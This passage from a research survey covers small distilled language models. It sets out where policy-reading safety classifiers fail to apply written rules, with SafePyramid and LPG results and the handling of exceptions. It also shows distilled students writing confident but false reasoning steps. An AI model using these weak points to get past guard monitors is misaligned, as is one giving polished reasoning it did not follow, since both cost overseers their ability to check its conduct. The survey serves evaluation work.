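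The main objection is that a larger model of the same generation will understand language better, however narrow the task. The researchers reply that studies showing this trend compare models of the same design without fine-tuning, and that agents break hard problems into parts simple enough for a small model. The second reply applies better to some rulebooks than others. A program can check separately whether a withdrawal was spent on a home or on tuition, but someone has to know in advance that these are the right questions. The researchers also concede that large providers may stay cheaper because they keep their machines busy, which is consistent with the earlier break-even calculation.

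Their evidence that small models are capable enough comes mostly from general benchmarks. For example, they report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the same model scored 11.99% on hospital records. This shows that a general benchmark is a poor way to choose a model for specialized work. It doesn't refute their main claim, since nobody had trained the model for hospital work.

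Narrow tests give better support for the claim that small models can match larger ones. Rosenblat (2026), in *When Smaller Models Win*, describes several, including one in which a 4-billion-parameter model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some search benchmarks and another in which a small model beat the GPT-5 series in a few kinds of negotiation. He also suggests that the important limit may be whether an organisation can run a model itself, not whether the model has fewer than 10 billion parameters. Compressed models of 20 to 27 billion parameters now fit on one consumer graphics card and do well without fine-tuning. For a hospital or tax office with private data, such a model is a serious alternative to a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter one. Most of the studies above left these models out of their comparisons.

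Distil Labs, which sells an automated platform for training small models, makes the bolder claim that students of 3 to 4 billion parameters consistently match or beat teachers of 70 to 120 billion. In *Machine Learning Without Data*, by Golebiowski, Gryka and colleagues, a customer supplies a task description and 10 to 50 examples, and the teacher writes about 10,000 more. A 3-billion-parameter Llama student beat its 70-billion-parameter teacher on nine of ten tests, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student matched or beat a 120-billion-parameter teacher on seven of eight. The exception both times was Banking77, which requires sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories.

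The company ran the tests itself, but the pattern is believable for the tasks it chose, which were sorting text, extracting fields, answering questions and calling tools. The student's largest lead over the 70-billion-parameter teacher, 70% to 50%, was on ordering pizza through a software tool, where an answer had to match the reference exactly to count. Thousands of training examples teach that format better than a few examples in a prompt. On the two datasets of shop listings and mental-health messages, a student trained only on the customer's few examples came within 3 points of the teacher, so these tasks were probably not hard.

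Golebiowski and colleagues say the students succeed partly because filters remove the teacher's mistakes. The filters they describe check the length, format, structure and originality of each example, but not whether the answer is right. Distilling a rulebook with exceptions requires checking the answers. None of the ten tasks requires combining rules, so the results don't show that a student trained this way could do it.

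The opposing view is that a student model learns its teacher's style without closing the gap in ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Yet the students barely improved on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes got worse.

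The student models learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also did so 13% of the time, and the student 81%. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One student's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. This is worrying for anyone who reviews a tax decision by reading the reasoning, because a confident, well-organised trace may come more from imitation than from applying the statute.

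But the same study contains some of the best early evidence for specialized small models. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before imitation training and 15% after imitating ChatGPT on all kinds of requests. When the model instead imitated ChatGPT on 6,000 questions of the same kind as the test, it scored 27%, which closed 7 of the 11 points between its original score and ChatGPT's 31%.

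The models in that study are now out of date, but later work has found similar problems with imitation in narrower settings. Zhuang and colleagues' small model got worse at maths after copying a larger model's traces. When Nagar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the reference reasoning and answers instead of by reinforcement learning, its score fell from 75% to 52%. They attribute the drop to the student learning to give one short answer, while the rubric rewards thorough ones. The same method raised the weaker MedGemma-4B from 27% to 53%. As in the earlier teacher studies, imitation helped the weaker model but harmed the one that could already do the task in its own way.

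Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model helps more than further imitation data, and Zhuang and colleagues' results support this, with a 28-point gap between two generations of tiny model. This conclusion conflicts only partly with the Nvidia researchers' view, since both allow that a small model can learn one narrow task from examples. They disagree about how much ability the task needs beyond the examples, and for a rulebook that depends on how often a case arises that the trainer did not foresee. A student that converts a form into a fixed set of fields may never encounter such a case, but one that decides whether a combination of exceptions cancels a tax will encounter them regularly, and there the stronger base model should do better. No study in the table gives a tuned student and a current large model the same statute and then adds an exception neither has seen,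 which would test this directly.

### Best and dependable performance

An average score also doesn't show how consistently a model gets the same case right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 18 models from leading providers. Its test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three slightly changed variants, which might use different names or reorder the clauses.

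Each model answered every question six times. If it got c of the six right, then its single-try accuracy is c/6, and the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four from c. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but the chance of four correct attempts in a row is only 5/15, or 33%. To count as fully dependable on a family, the model must get all 16 attempts right, four for each question. A model that is right five times in six on each question in a family would manage this about 1% of the time.

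The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, solved every family at least once, and averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Among a dozen models that Kelly and colleagues highlight, even the least dependable got at least one answer right in 98.5% or more of the families, but it got all 16 right in only 18.6%.

Models fail ordinary easy questions less often than these numbers suggest, because the test included only questions that at least one of a panel of models had got wrong. A single person working without tools also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right. Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the top models should be steadier on a written rulebook. The models tested were general-purpose, so the results don't show whether a small specialized model would be more or less dependable.

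Narrow training may help. Staniek and colleagues' student model added up its organ scores more consistently than the prompted 70-billion-parameter model did. But a student trained on thousands of examples with the same phrasing may make mistakes when the phrasing changes, and an ordinary test set in the training style won't reveal them.

Testing whether a model applies a rulebook consistently takes little effort. For the woman who withdraws $15,000 and spends it on a first home and tuition, the tester can change her name, mention the tuition before the house, or write the amounts in words, and the tax is still zero. If the student answers the original and these three variants four times each and gets 15 of the 16 right, its average is 94%, but two people with identical facts could receive different decisions. Most benchmarks would count that as a good result, but a tax office would have to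 explain the difference to the person wrongly taxed.

Running the student several times on each live case can also catch some errors, since a case with conflicting answers can go to a person or a larger model. The extra runs take little compute with a small model, but they do not catch a misreading that the student makes every time.

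## Small safety classifiers that apply a written policy

A company that runs a chatbot usually has a second model, called a guard model, read the conversations and flag anything the company does not allow. The guard model checks every message, so it has to be fast and cheap to run. Many guard models have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Older guard models learned a fixed list of harms during training. But a video app for teenagers and a forum for gamers need different rules, and both may change them at short notice. Newer guard models take a company's written policy in the prompt, along with the conversation, and identify which rules the conversation breaks.

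In a typical case from *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), someone at a startup asks a chatbot how to store voice recordings from a smart-home device without asking for consent each time. Over ten exchanges, the chatbot suggests cloud services, database fields and a snippet of code, while repeatedly telling the user to see a lawyer. The conversation breaks six of the policy's 17 rules. It does not break the rule that forbids methods for re-identifying anonymised voices, but a guard that only matches topics would wrongly flag that rule too, because the chatbot discussed anonymising the recordings.

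The best-known guards that read a policy are OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which have 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, so neither is small in the sense used here. OpenAI made them by fine-tuning its open gpt-oss models to reason from a policy supplied by the developer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), anyone may download, change and use them. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test that applies several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if every label is right. The 20-billion-parameter guard scored 43.6%, against 32.1% for the model it started from and 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. Fine-tuning for this one job let a mid-sized model match OpenAI's leading model of the time, although both got more than half of the cases wrong.

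### Training a guard on policy-based traces

Most moderation data sets contain texts and labels but no reasoning. To train a classifier that reasons, *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave a teacher model the policy, the text and the correct label, and had it write a reasoning trace. Rejection sampling by final answer doesn't help because the teacher was given the answer. The trace can still cite an irrelevant rule, or describe a serious danger and then conclude that the text is safe.

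Wang and colleagues therefore used a judge to score each trace on two points. G measures whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly, and E measures whether the decision follows from the reasoning. They kept a trace only if

S = λG + (1 − λ)E

was above a threshold, where λ sets the balance between the two. For a 7-billion-parameter student, the full filter gave an average F1 of 81.6 on detecting harmful requests. Dropping the policy check lowered this to 79.9, and dropping the consistency check lowered it to 80.9.

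Because S is an average, a high consistency score (E) can make up for a low policy score (G), which is a weakness when the formula is applied to a rulebook. If the judge marks out of 10 and λ is 0.5, a trace with 6 for policy and 10 for consistency gets the same S as one with 8 for both. A trainer most needs to remove traces that misread a rule and then faithfully follow the misreading, so requiring a minimum on both scores would be safer.

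In a further training stage, Wang and colleagues tried to tie the student's decisions to its reasoning internally. They identified the parts of the network most involved in writing the reasoning and those most involved in the decision, and summarised the activity of each as a list of numbers, r and d. They then added a term to the loss that keeps these close to r* and d*, the values on highly consistent traces:

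‖r − r*‖² + ‖d − d*‖² + η‖(d − r) − (d* − r*)‖²

This stage added 0.5 points on harmful requests and 0.9 on harmful replies. Using direct preference optimisation instead gave slightly more consistent traces but lower accuracy, so a high consistency score does not guarantee good decisions.

ConsisGuard's final scores were less than one point above those of GuardReasoner-8B, an earlier guard trained on reasoning traces. The tests also use general categories of harm, with no exceptions or policy changes. The study is more useful for its method of filtering traces than as evidence that a student model can follow a new policy.

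Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, trained a model for policies that change. They first tested whether existing guards use the policy they receive. For each unsafe conversation, they deleted only the rules it broke, so the correct answer became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its answer 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically on custom policies, changed its answer only 36% of the time. Shuffling the rules lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. It evidently relied partly on general harmfulness and on the position of rules in the list. Organisations can quickly run both checks on their own guards.

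In every LPG trace, the model first states the user's underlying intent, then picks out the relevant rules and assesses each one, and finally gives a verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". Stating the intent first helps with requests disguised as role play or hypothetical questions. Li and colleagues trained on about 40,000 examples and varied the list of rules from one example to the next, so that the student could not memorise the rules or their order.

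Writing out the first two stages takes several seconds, so LPG compresses them. A model normally uses each word it chooses as its next input. LPG instead passes its internal state through a small trained layer and uses the result as the next input, four times for intent and six times for the rules. Only the verdict appears as text. During training, the student also has to reconstruct a short summary of each stage from these ten steps, which keeps their content tied to the policy. The drawback is that a reviewer sees which rule the guard applied but not why.

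Another way to make a guard use its policy is to train it on pairs of cases that differ in one respect. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents. In some pairs, the agent takes the same actions, such as sending a file, but one policy allows them and the other forbids them. Other pairs share a policy but differ in one fact, such as whether the user had authorised the action. The policies have between 1 and 100 rules.

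Feng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with partial credit. An exact list of broken rules earns 1, an unreadable answer earns −1, and most other lists earn

−0.5 + F + 0.25F′

where F is twice the number of rules the guard's list shares with the correct list, divided by the combined length of the two lists. F′ is a similar measure that also takes order into account. If the agent broke rules 3 and 7 and the guard lists only rule 3, F and F′ are both 0.67 and the reward is 0.33. A plain right-or-wrong reward would treat this answer like a complete miss.

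Their 4-billion-parameter guard correctly classified 89.3% of cases as compliant or not on their own test, compared with 64.1% for DynaGuard-8B. On DynaBench, which DynaGuard's developers built, it scored 71.8% and DynaGuard-8B scored 80.1%. Each guard scored higher on its own developers' test, so a third party's test of both is more informative.

### SafePyramid

SafePyramid comes closest to such a test. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, wrote 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including privacy, fraud and academic integrity. Each conversation has three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies and 61,699 distinct rules.

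| Level | What the policy contains | Rules per policy | Rules broken per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rules that a guard can judge one by one | 16.1 | 5.5 |
| 1 | The same rules, plus exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 6.3 |
| 2 | Similar kinds of rule in an invented framework with invented terms | 33.0 | 6.8 |

At level 1, an exception can cancel a violation. In one case, a user faces a deadline and pressure from an editor, which triggers an exception that waives a rule the chatbot had otherwise broken. But the exception also requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until lawyers approve, which it fails to do. A condition can create a violation. When a user says that a project is only for research, a condition requires written consent, and an otherwise acceptable answer becomes a violation.

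The guard has to list exactly the rules that the conversation broke. The main score, the rule matching rate, gives partial credit for near misses. If a conversation breaks six rules, a perfect list scores 100%. A list that omits one rule, wrongly adds one, or does both scores 50%, and anything worse scores 0%.

Zhang and colleagues ran the test in two ways. In one, the model reads the whole policy and produces the list. In the other, the model judges one rule at a time, given the parts of the policy relevant to that rule, and a program assembles the list. The table shows the rule matching rate in per cent.

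| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole policy** | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7 | 56.8 | 32.9 | 54.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 56.8 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 23.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 55.7 | 8.8 | 0.9 | 22.5 |
| **One rule at a time** | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5 | 69.9 | 32.1 | 55.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 65.3 | 64.7 | 27.2 | 52.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 58.3 | 53.4 | 21.9 | 44.5 |
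| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B | 46.9 | 25.8 | 10.0 | 27.6 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 17.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 6.5 |

The larger OpenAI guard scored less than half as high as GPT-5.5 when given the whole policy, but came within about 3 points of it when given one prepared rule at a time. Nearly all of this gain came at levels 1 and 2, so the guard could judge a rule reasonably well once someone had worked out which other rules affected it.

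That is encouraging for smaller models because an organisation has to work out how its rules interact only once for each version of the policy, and a large model or an expert could do this in advance. Checking a conversation then takes one model call per rule, or about 33 calls for a level 2 policy. At level 2, however, preparation did not help GPT-5.5, and it still left the 120-billion-parameter guard at 27.2%. The invented terms make this level a harsher test than most real policy changes, which use ordinary words.

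The small guards did much worse. FlexGuard averaged 27.6% and DynaGuard 6.5%, even with one rule at a time. Their training partly explains this. DynaGuard's developers worked with rules like "Never use emojis", and FlexGuard's developers built it to adjust how strictly it grades content within preset risk categories. SafePyramid didn't test LPG or either of the two guards called AdaGuard, so it shows how poorly some existing 8-billion-parameter guards handle interacting rules, but not how well a model of that size could learn to handle them.

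GPT-5.5 is also a weaker baseline than it appears, because the scores exclude refusals and it refused to answer in 7.9% of cases, presumably because of the subject matter. If refusals count as failures, its average drops from 54.2% to about 50%, and the top six large models are within 2 points of each other. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5 with newer models, but nobody seems to have published SafePyramid results for them.

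### Why exceptions are hard

The most common mistakes differ by level. At level 0, models match key words without checking who said what. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes blamed the chatbot for a claim that the chatbot was only quoting or denying. At level 1, most models make more mistakes on exceptions than on any other kind of rule, often because they notice a phrase that fits an exception and overlook other facts that rule it out. In the tax example, a model making this mistake would see the words "first home" and waive the tax for a woman who sold a house last year.

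At level 2, more of the errors involve conditions. GPT-5.5 handled one type of condition correctly in ordinary language, but when the same condition used invented terms, it listed the condition as a broken rule instead of using it to decide whether another rule applied.

*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) found the same weakness outside content moderation. The researchers extracted simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries, and made each one more complicated over five rounds. They then wrote 96 scenarios that each require five of these rules, and gave 11 large models a pool of 200 rules to choose from. The models correctly applied rules with an exception 34.6% of the time, the lowest rate among six rule types, compared with 42.7% for rules that conflict with another rule and 40.6% for rules that nothing can override.

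About three-quarters of the answers that cited all five of the right rules still went wrong in connecting one step to the next. Scores fell as the chain of steps got longer, from 68 out of 100 for two steps to 40 for three and 31 for four.

Yu and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could, which probably lowered all these scores. The gap between exceptions and the other two types given here is modest, at 6 to 8 points, but it is in the same direction as in SafePyramid, where the researchers built the rules quite differently. Training data for a small guard should include plenty of cases in which an exception nearly applies but doesn't, since a guard that has seen only valid exceptions has had no training in checking for the missing condition.

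### How errors add up across rules

A guard model can judge individual rules very accurately and still get many policies wrong. If it judges each rule correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n rules in a policy right with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per rule | 10 rules | 20 rules | 33 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 18% | 1% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 51% | 13% |
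| 99.5% | 95% | 90% | 85% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

If a guard judges each rule correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets at least one of 20 rules wrong in about a third of conversations. Real errors tend to cluster, because one misread fact can affect several rules, so the chance of a fully correct list is somewhat higher than in the table.

The same formula run backwards gives a rough accuracy per rule from the share of SafePyramid lists that were exactly right.

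| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, exact lists | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, implied accuracy per rule | 96.2% | 96.4% | 94.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, exact lists | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, implied accuracy per rule | 94.3% | 87.3% | 82.8% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop from level 0 to level 1 to the difficulty of exceptions and conditions. For GPT-5.5, most of the drop may come from having 29 rules to get right instead of 16, since its implied accuracy per rule hardly changed. Their separate figures for missed and wrongly listed rules are also nearly the same for GPT-5.5 at both levels. But the OpenAI guard's accuracy per rule fell by 7 points, so the exceptions and conditions must have caused much of its drop.

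Labeling errors add up in the same way. Large models wrote the SafePyramid conversations and policies, and three of them voted on each label. Human experts reviewed a random sample and agreed with the labels over 90% of the time. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a perfect guard would match all the labels for a 16-rule policy only 72% of the time. There is also no human score for comparison, so the best achievable result is unknown and may be well below 100%.

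For a company that only needs to know whether to block a conversation, the main problem with a long policy is false alarms. If a conversation breaks six rules, a guard that misses one of them will still flag it. But with a 20-rule policy, a guard that has a 0.5% false-positive rate on each rule will flag 9.5% of the conversations that break no rules. A service with 100,000 such conversations a day would wrongly flag about 9,500 of them. If a larger model rechecked these and cleared nine in ten, about 950 would remain.

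### Whether a guard needs to reason

Reasoning makes a guard slower and more expensive, so it is worth using only if it makes the guard more accurate. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested whether it does by training the same model twice on the same 127,465 examples, once on reasoning traces and labels and once on labels alone. The models had to judge whether a request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the chatbot had refused. The table gives the average F1 on public tests.

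| Model | Trained with reasoning | Trained on labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1.24 billion | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| T5, 220 million | 73.0 | 80.0 |
| LeanGuard, 395 million | — | 82.9 |

LeanGuard, Na's own guard, reads the whole text at once and outputs only labels. It slightly outscored GuardReasoner-3B, which writes out its reasoning and scored 82.5, and needed about a hundredth of the computation of the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner. When both guards were set to flag only 1% of harmless texts, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones, compared with 10.1% for the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner.

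Na argues that reasoning guards decide first and justify the decision afterwards. When he regenerated the guard's reasoning trace several times, the verdict changed on only 5% of inputs. This result is weaker evidence than the comparison in the table, because a guard that reasoned well would also reach the same verdict each time.

However, the tests in this study contain no written policy. The guard learns one fixed idea of harm, and each judgement takes a single step. Na expects reasoning to help with policies that take several steps to apply or combine rules. LeanGuard also needs retraining whenever the policy changes. Na points out that a quarter of the training data gives nearly the same accuracy, but that is still about 32,000 examples to label under the new policy.

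LPG provides a similar comparison on longer policies. Li and colleagues tested it on a modified version of DynaBench, whose original policies average about 14 rules. They shuffled the rules and, in some cases, removed the rule that had been broken.

| Version of the guard | Accuracy | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 68.1% | Not published |
| Ten compressed steps | 72.2% | 0.9 seconds |
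| Full written reasoning | 73.1% | About 4.2 seconds |

Here reasoning added 5 points, and the compressed version kept most of the gain. SafePyramid shows a similar pattern in a much larger model. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting tested to the highest hardly changed its score at level 0 but added 5.5 points at level 1 and 14.5 at level 2.

If reasoning helps only on some rules, a guard could save time by reasoning only on those. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard at the bank Capital One to do this. It is a different model from the AdaGuard by Feng and colleagues. For each rule, the Capital One model first labels the decision as easy or hard, then writes out reasoning only for the hard ones.

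The difficult part was teaching the guard when to reason. Whenever it chose to reason during reinforcement learning, Kazemi Rad and colleagues also had it answer the same question without reasoning, and based the reward on both answers.

| With reasoning | Without reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1.5 |
| Right | Right | 1.0, or 0.8 if the rule was easy |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
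| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

The guard soon reasoned about almost every rule without this comparison, but only about roughly a third of them with it, and was just as accurate. The table shows the finished guard's results on types of rule that were not in its training data. The times are averages over all the tests.

| Mode | F1 | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 86.6 | 2.6 seconds |
| Reasons on hard rules | 88.2 | 7.5 seconds |
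| Always reasons | 88.2 | 11.6 seconds |

On easy rules, reasoning made little difference, which agrees with Na's result. On hard rules, it raised the F1 score by 7 to 9 points, measured before the reinforcement learning stage. Towards the end of training, reasoning corrected a wrong answer on 23% of the rules the guard reasoned about, but changed a right answer to a wrong one on 17%.

The finished guard matched OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which has five times as many parameters. More reasoning lowered the OpenAI model's score on the unseen rules, from 86.7 at its lowest reasoning setting to 77.7 at its highest, where it took over a minute per case. Kazemi Rad and colleagues generated the unseen rules with the same process as the training data, so their guard may do worse on a policy that a company's lawyers wrote.

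The choice also depends on how many labelled examples a company has. OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. For its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content worth checking and sends only that to a slower model that reasons from the policy. In some cases the slower model runs after the user has seen the reply, and OpenAI steps in if the model finds a problem.

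## Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

The final answer to a tax case is a dollar amount or a yes or no, while the reasoning trace behind it may contain a dozen claims about the facts and the law. Checking only the answer tests few of those claims, so a student model's score can rise while its reasoning gets worse. This matters if a reviewer relies on the trace, a tax office sends it to the taxpayer, or someone trains another model on it.

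A trace with the right answer can still fail in three ways. The table uses the example of the 45-year-old woman who spends $8,000 on her first home and owes no additional tax.

| Question | A failure that leaves the answer at $0 | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Are the steps true? | The trace gives her age as 60 | Check each step against the case and the rules |
| Do the steps follow from the rules? | The trace exempts her because she bought a house, without checking that it is her first | Compare each step with the provision it applies |
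| Did the steps produce the answer? | The trace is sound, but the student would have answered $0 whatever it had written | Change the case or the trace and see whether the answer changes |

The derivation correctness that Staniek and colleagues measured answers the middle question by running the rule as code. Most rulebooks need other methods.

### Better answers, more false steps

The most thorough check of whether the reasoning steps are true is in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which distilled DeepSeek-V3.2 into Qwen3-8B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The teacher wrote two traces with correct answers for each of 10,178 training questions.

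To test the answers, they sampled 64 traces for each of 1,273 new questions and took a majority vote. To test the reasoning, they split the first of those traces into steps and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge every step separately. The judge received the question, the correct option and one step, with an instruction to ignore tone and confidence. It labelled each step correct, wrong or uncertain, and the step-error rate is

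wrong steps / (wrong steps + correct steps)

| Measure | Student before training | Student after training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer per question | 72.9% | 76.3% | — |
| Accuracy, majority vote of 64 | 74.7% | 84.1% | — |
| Calibration error (explained below) | 0.096 | 0.034 | — |
| Step-error rate | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Wrong steps per trace | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Correct steps per trace | 5.6 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

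The last two rows are calculated from the published counts. After training, the student wrote shorter traces, with about a third more wrong steps and over 40% fewer correct ones. The 50.3% step-error rate is for all steps pooled together. When averaged by question, the rate rose by 16.1 points.

On one question, the student chose the right option both before and after training, and each time its reasoning trace included a reason for rejecting option C. That reason was correct before training, but afterward the student confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

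Two clinical experts then independently judged 450 steps, 150 from each of the untrained student, the trained student and the teacher, without knowing which model had written them. One found that the student's error rate was 13.0 points higher after training, and the other found that it was 12.9 points higher.

The overall error rate was higher after training, but the amount of cautious wording, such as "may" or "suggests", barely changed, so a reader would have had little warning. Cautious wording still marked the weaker steps within a trace. Steps with such words were about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than other steps, both before and after training.

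### Why the score rose anyway

Most of the student's accuracy gain came from questions it had nearly got right before training. On 196 questions, the correct option had come second in the untrained student's vote. Training raised the correct option's average share of the vote across all questions only from 71.4% to 76.2%, but that was enough to make it win on 123 of those 196. Across all questions, 159 answers changed from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. The step-error rate rose by 19.3 points on the questions where the correct option had been second, and by 15.1 points on those the student had already answered correctly.

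Training also made the student's confidence more accurate. Calibration error measures the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence and calculates

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a student decides 100 tax cases. It is 90% confident in 60 of them and gets 48 right, or 80%. It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 26 right, or 65%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A perfectly calibrated student would score 0.

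A low calibration error is useful because it lets a system send doubtful cases to a person. But the measure compares confidence only with whether the final answer is correct, so a student model could have a calibration error of 0 and still write a false step in every trace.

### What the controls show

Even on the 784 questions where the audited traces reached the right option both before and after training, the step-error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Reusing the student's correct answers as training data would therefore pass on many more false steps after training than before.

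Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other students and a weaker teacher. The table gives each figure before and after training.

| Student | Teacher | Accuracy | Step-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.7% → 84.1% | 30.6% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 74.7% → 78.8% | 30.6% → 41.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.9% → 86.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
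| Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |

The accuracy figures in the first three rows come from a vote over 64 traces, and the others come from a single trace. The last four step-error rates are based on 500 questions each. The weaker teacher improved the answers less, but it also did less damage to the reasoning. The larger Qwen students also got worse, but by 6 to 8 points instead of 20. Jiang and colleagues trained each student only once, so small differences between rows could be chance.

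Some of the damage came from traces that the teacher wrote already knowing the answer. When DeepSeek-V3.2 failed a question five times in a row, it was shown the correct option and asked to reason towards it. This produced only 870 of the 20,356 traces. A student trained without them had a gap of 11.8 points on 500 questions, compared with 16.0 for the original student, so about 4% of the traces caused roughly a quarter of the increase.

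Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, isolated this effect in mathematics. They had Qwen3-8B write traces for the same 935 problems with and without the answer in its prompt, and kept only traces that ended correctly. A copy of the model trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1% on 500 competition problems, while a copy trained on traces written with it scored 78.9%. Traces written with the answer in the prompt tended to state it early and then justify it. Telling the model to derive the answer before stating it raised the 78.9% score to 90.7%.

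Lee and colleagues found no such loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, where the student doesn't have to derive anything. That may be why the hinted traces in the medical study made the steps worse without clearly lowering accuracy. Showing the teacher the answer is common, and both Magister and colleagues and the developers of ConsisGuard did it. For a rulebook, it is safer to have an expert or a program write the traces for cases the teacher can't solve.

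### How far to trust a model as judge

The size of the increase depends heavily on the judge. The table gives the step-error rates that different judges found for the main student and its teacher.

| Judge | Before training | After training | Teacher | Steps left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% | 4% to 9% |
| GLM-4-32B | 9.7% | 17.3% | 6.9% | 61% to 69% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 18.2% | 26.0% | 12.7% | 67% to 76% |
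| Clinical expert 1 | 22.8% | 35.8% | 4.4% | Very few |
| Clinical expert 2 | 23.7% | 36.6% | 8.3% | Very few |

All five judges rated the teacher's steps the most reliable and the trained student's the least. Kimi's figure of 50.3% is probably too high, since the experts put it at about 36%, though their sample excluded headings and steps Kimi left undecided. The two smaller judges are weak evidence because they left most steps undecided. If every undecided step counts as correct, the increase under Hunyuan-A13B shrinks to a quarter of a point.

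A judge's instructions also affect the result. With GLM-4-32B as the judge, the increase was 14.3 points under an ordinary prompt and 7.7 when it was told to ignore tone, so confident wording accounted for nearly half of the increase. Showing the judge the correct option can cause a different bias, because a step that reasonably considers another diagnosis may then look like an error. When Kimi judged 500 questions without the answer, the rate still rose from 28.8% to 46.2%. But the doubling of errors in steps that propose diagnoses, one of the most alarming results, shrank to a 10-point rise that could be due to chance.

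Judging each step alone also misses some errors, because the judge can't see that a step contradicts an earlier one or that the trace skipped a condition. Leaving out an exception may be the most common mistake in applying a rulebook, and every step in the trace can still be true.

### Where distillation improved the steps

Mistral-7B was the exception among the students, as its accuracy rose by 19 points and its step-error rate fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. Jiang and colleagues think it started out so weak that the teacher's traces taught it things it did not know, whereas the stronger students mainly learned to write like an expert. The drop in step errors is less certain than it looks, because the judge could not decide on 14.9% of the model's steps after training, compared with 0.1% before training. If undecided steps are included and counted as wrong, both error rates are about 57%.

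Distillation also did little harm on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. Qwen3-8B already got 92.6% right, the explanations were short, and the step-error rate only went from 9.2% to 8.6%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest when a short answer gives little evidence of whether a long explanation is correct and the student is good enough to copy the teacher's style without its knowledge. A yes/no decision under a statute with many exceptions fits that description well, but an organ-failure score fits it less well because a program can check the number at each step.

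Better answers and better reasoning can also occur together. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that produced more accurate answers than plain imitation, as well as reasoning traces that GPT-5.4 mini rated higher. But a method can beat imitation and still leave the student's reasoning steps worse than they were before training.

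### Steps that break the rules

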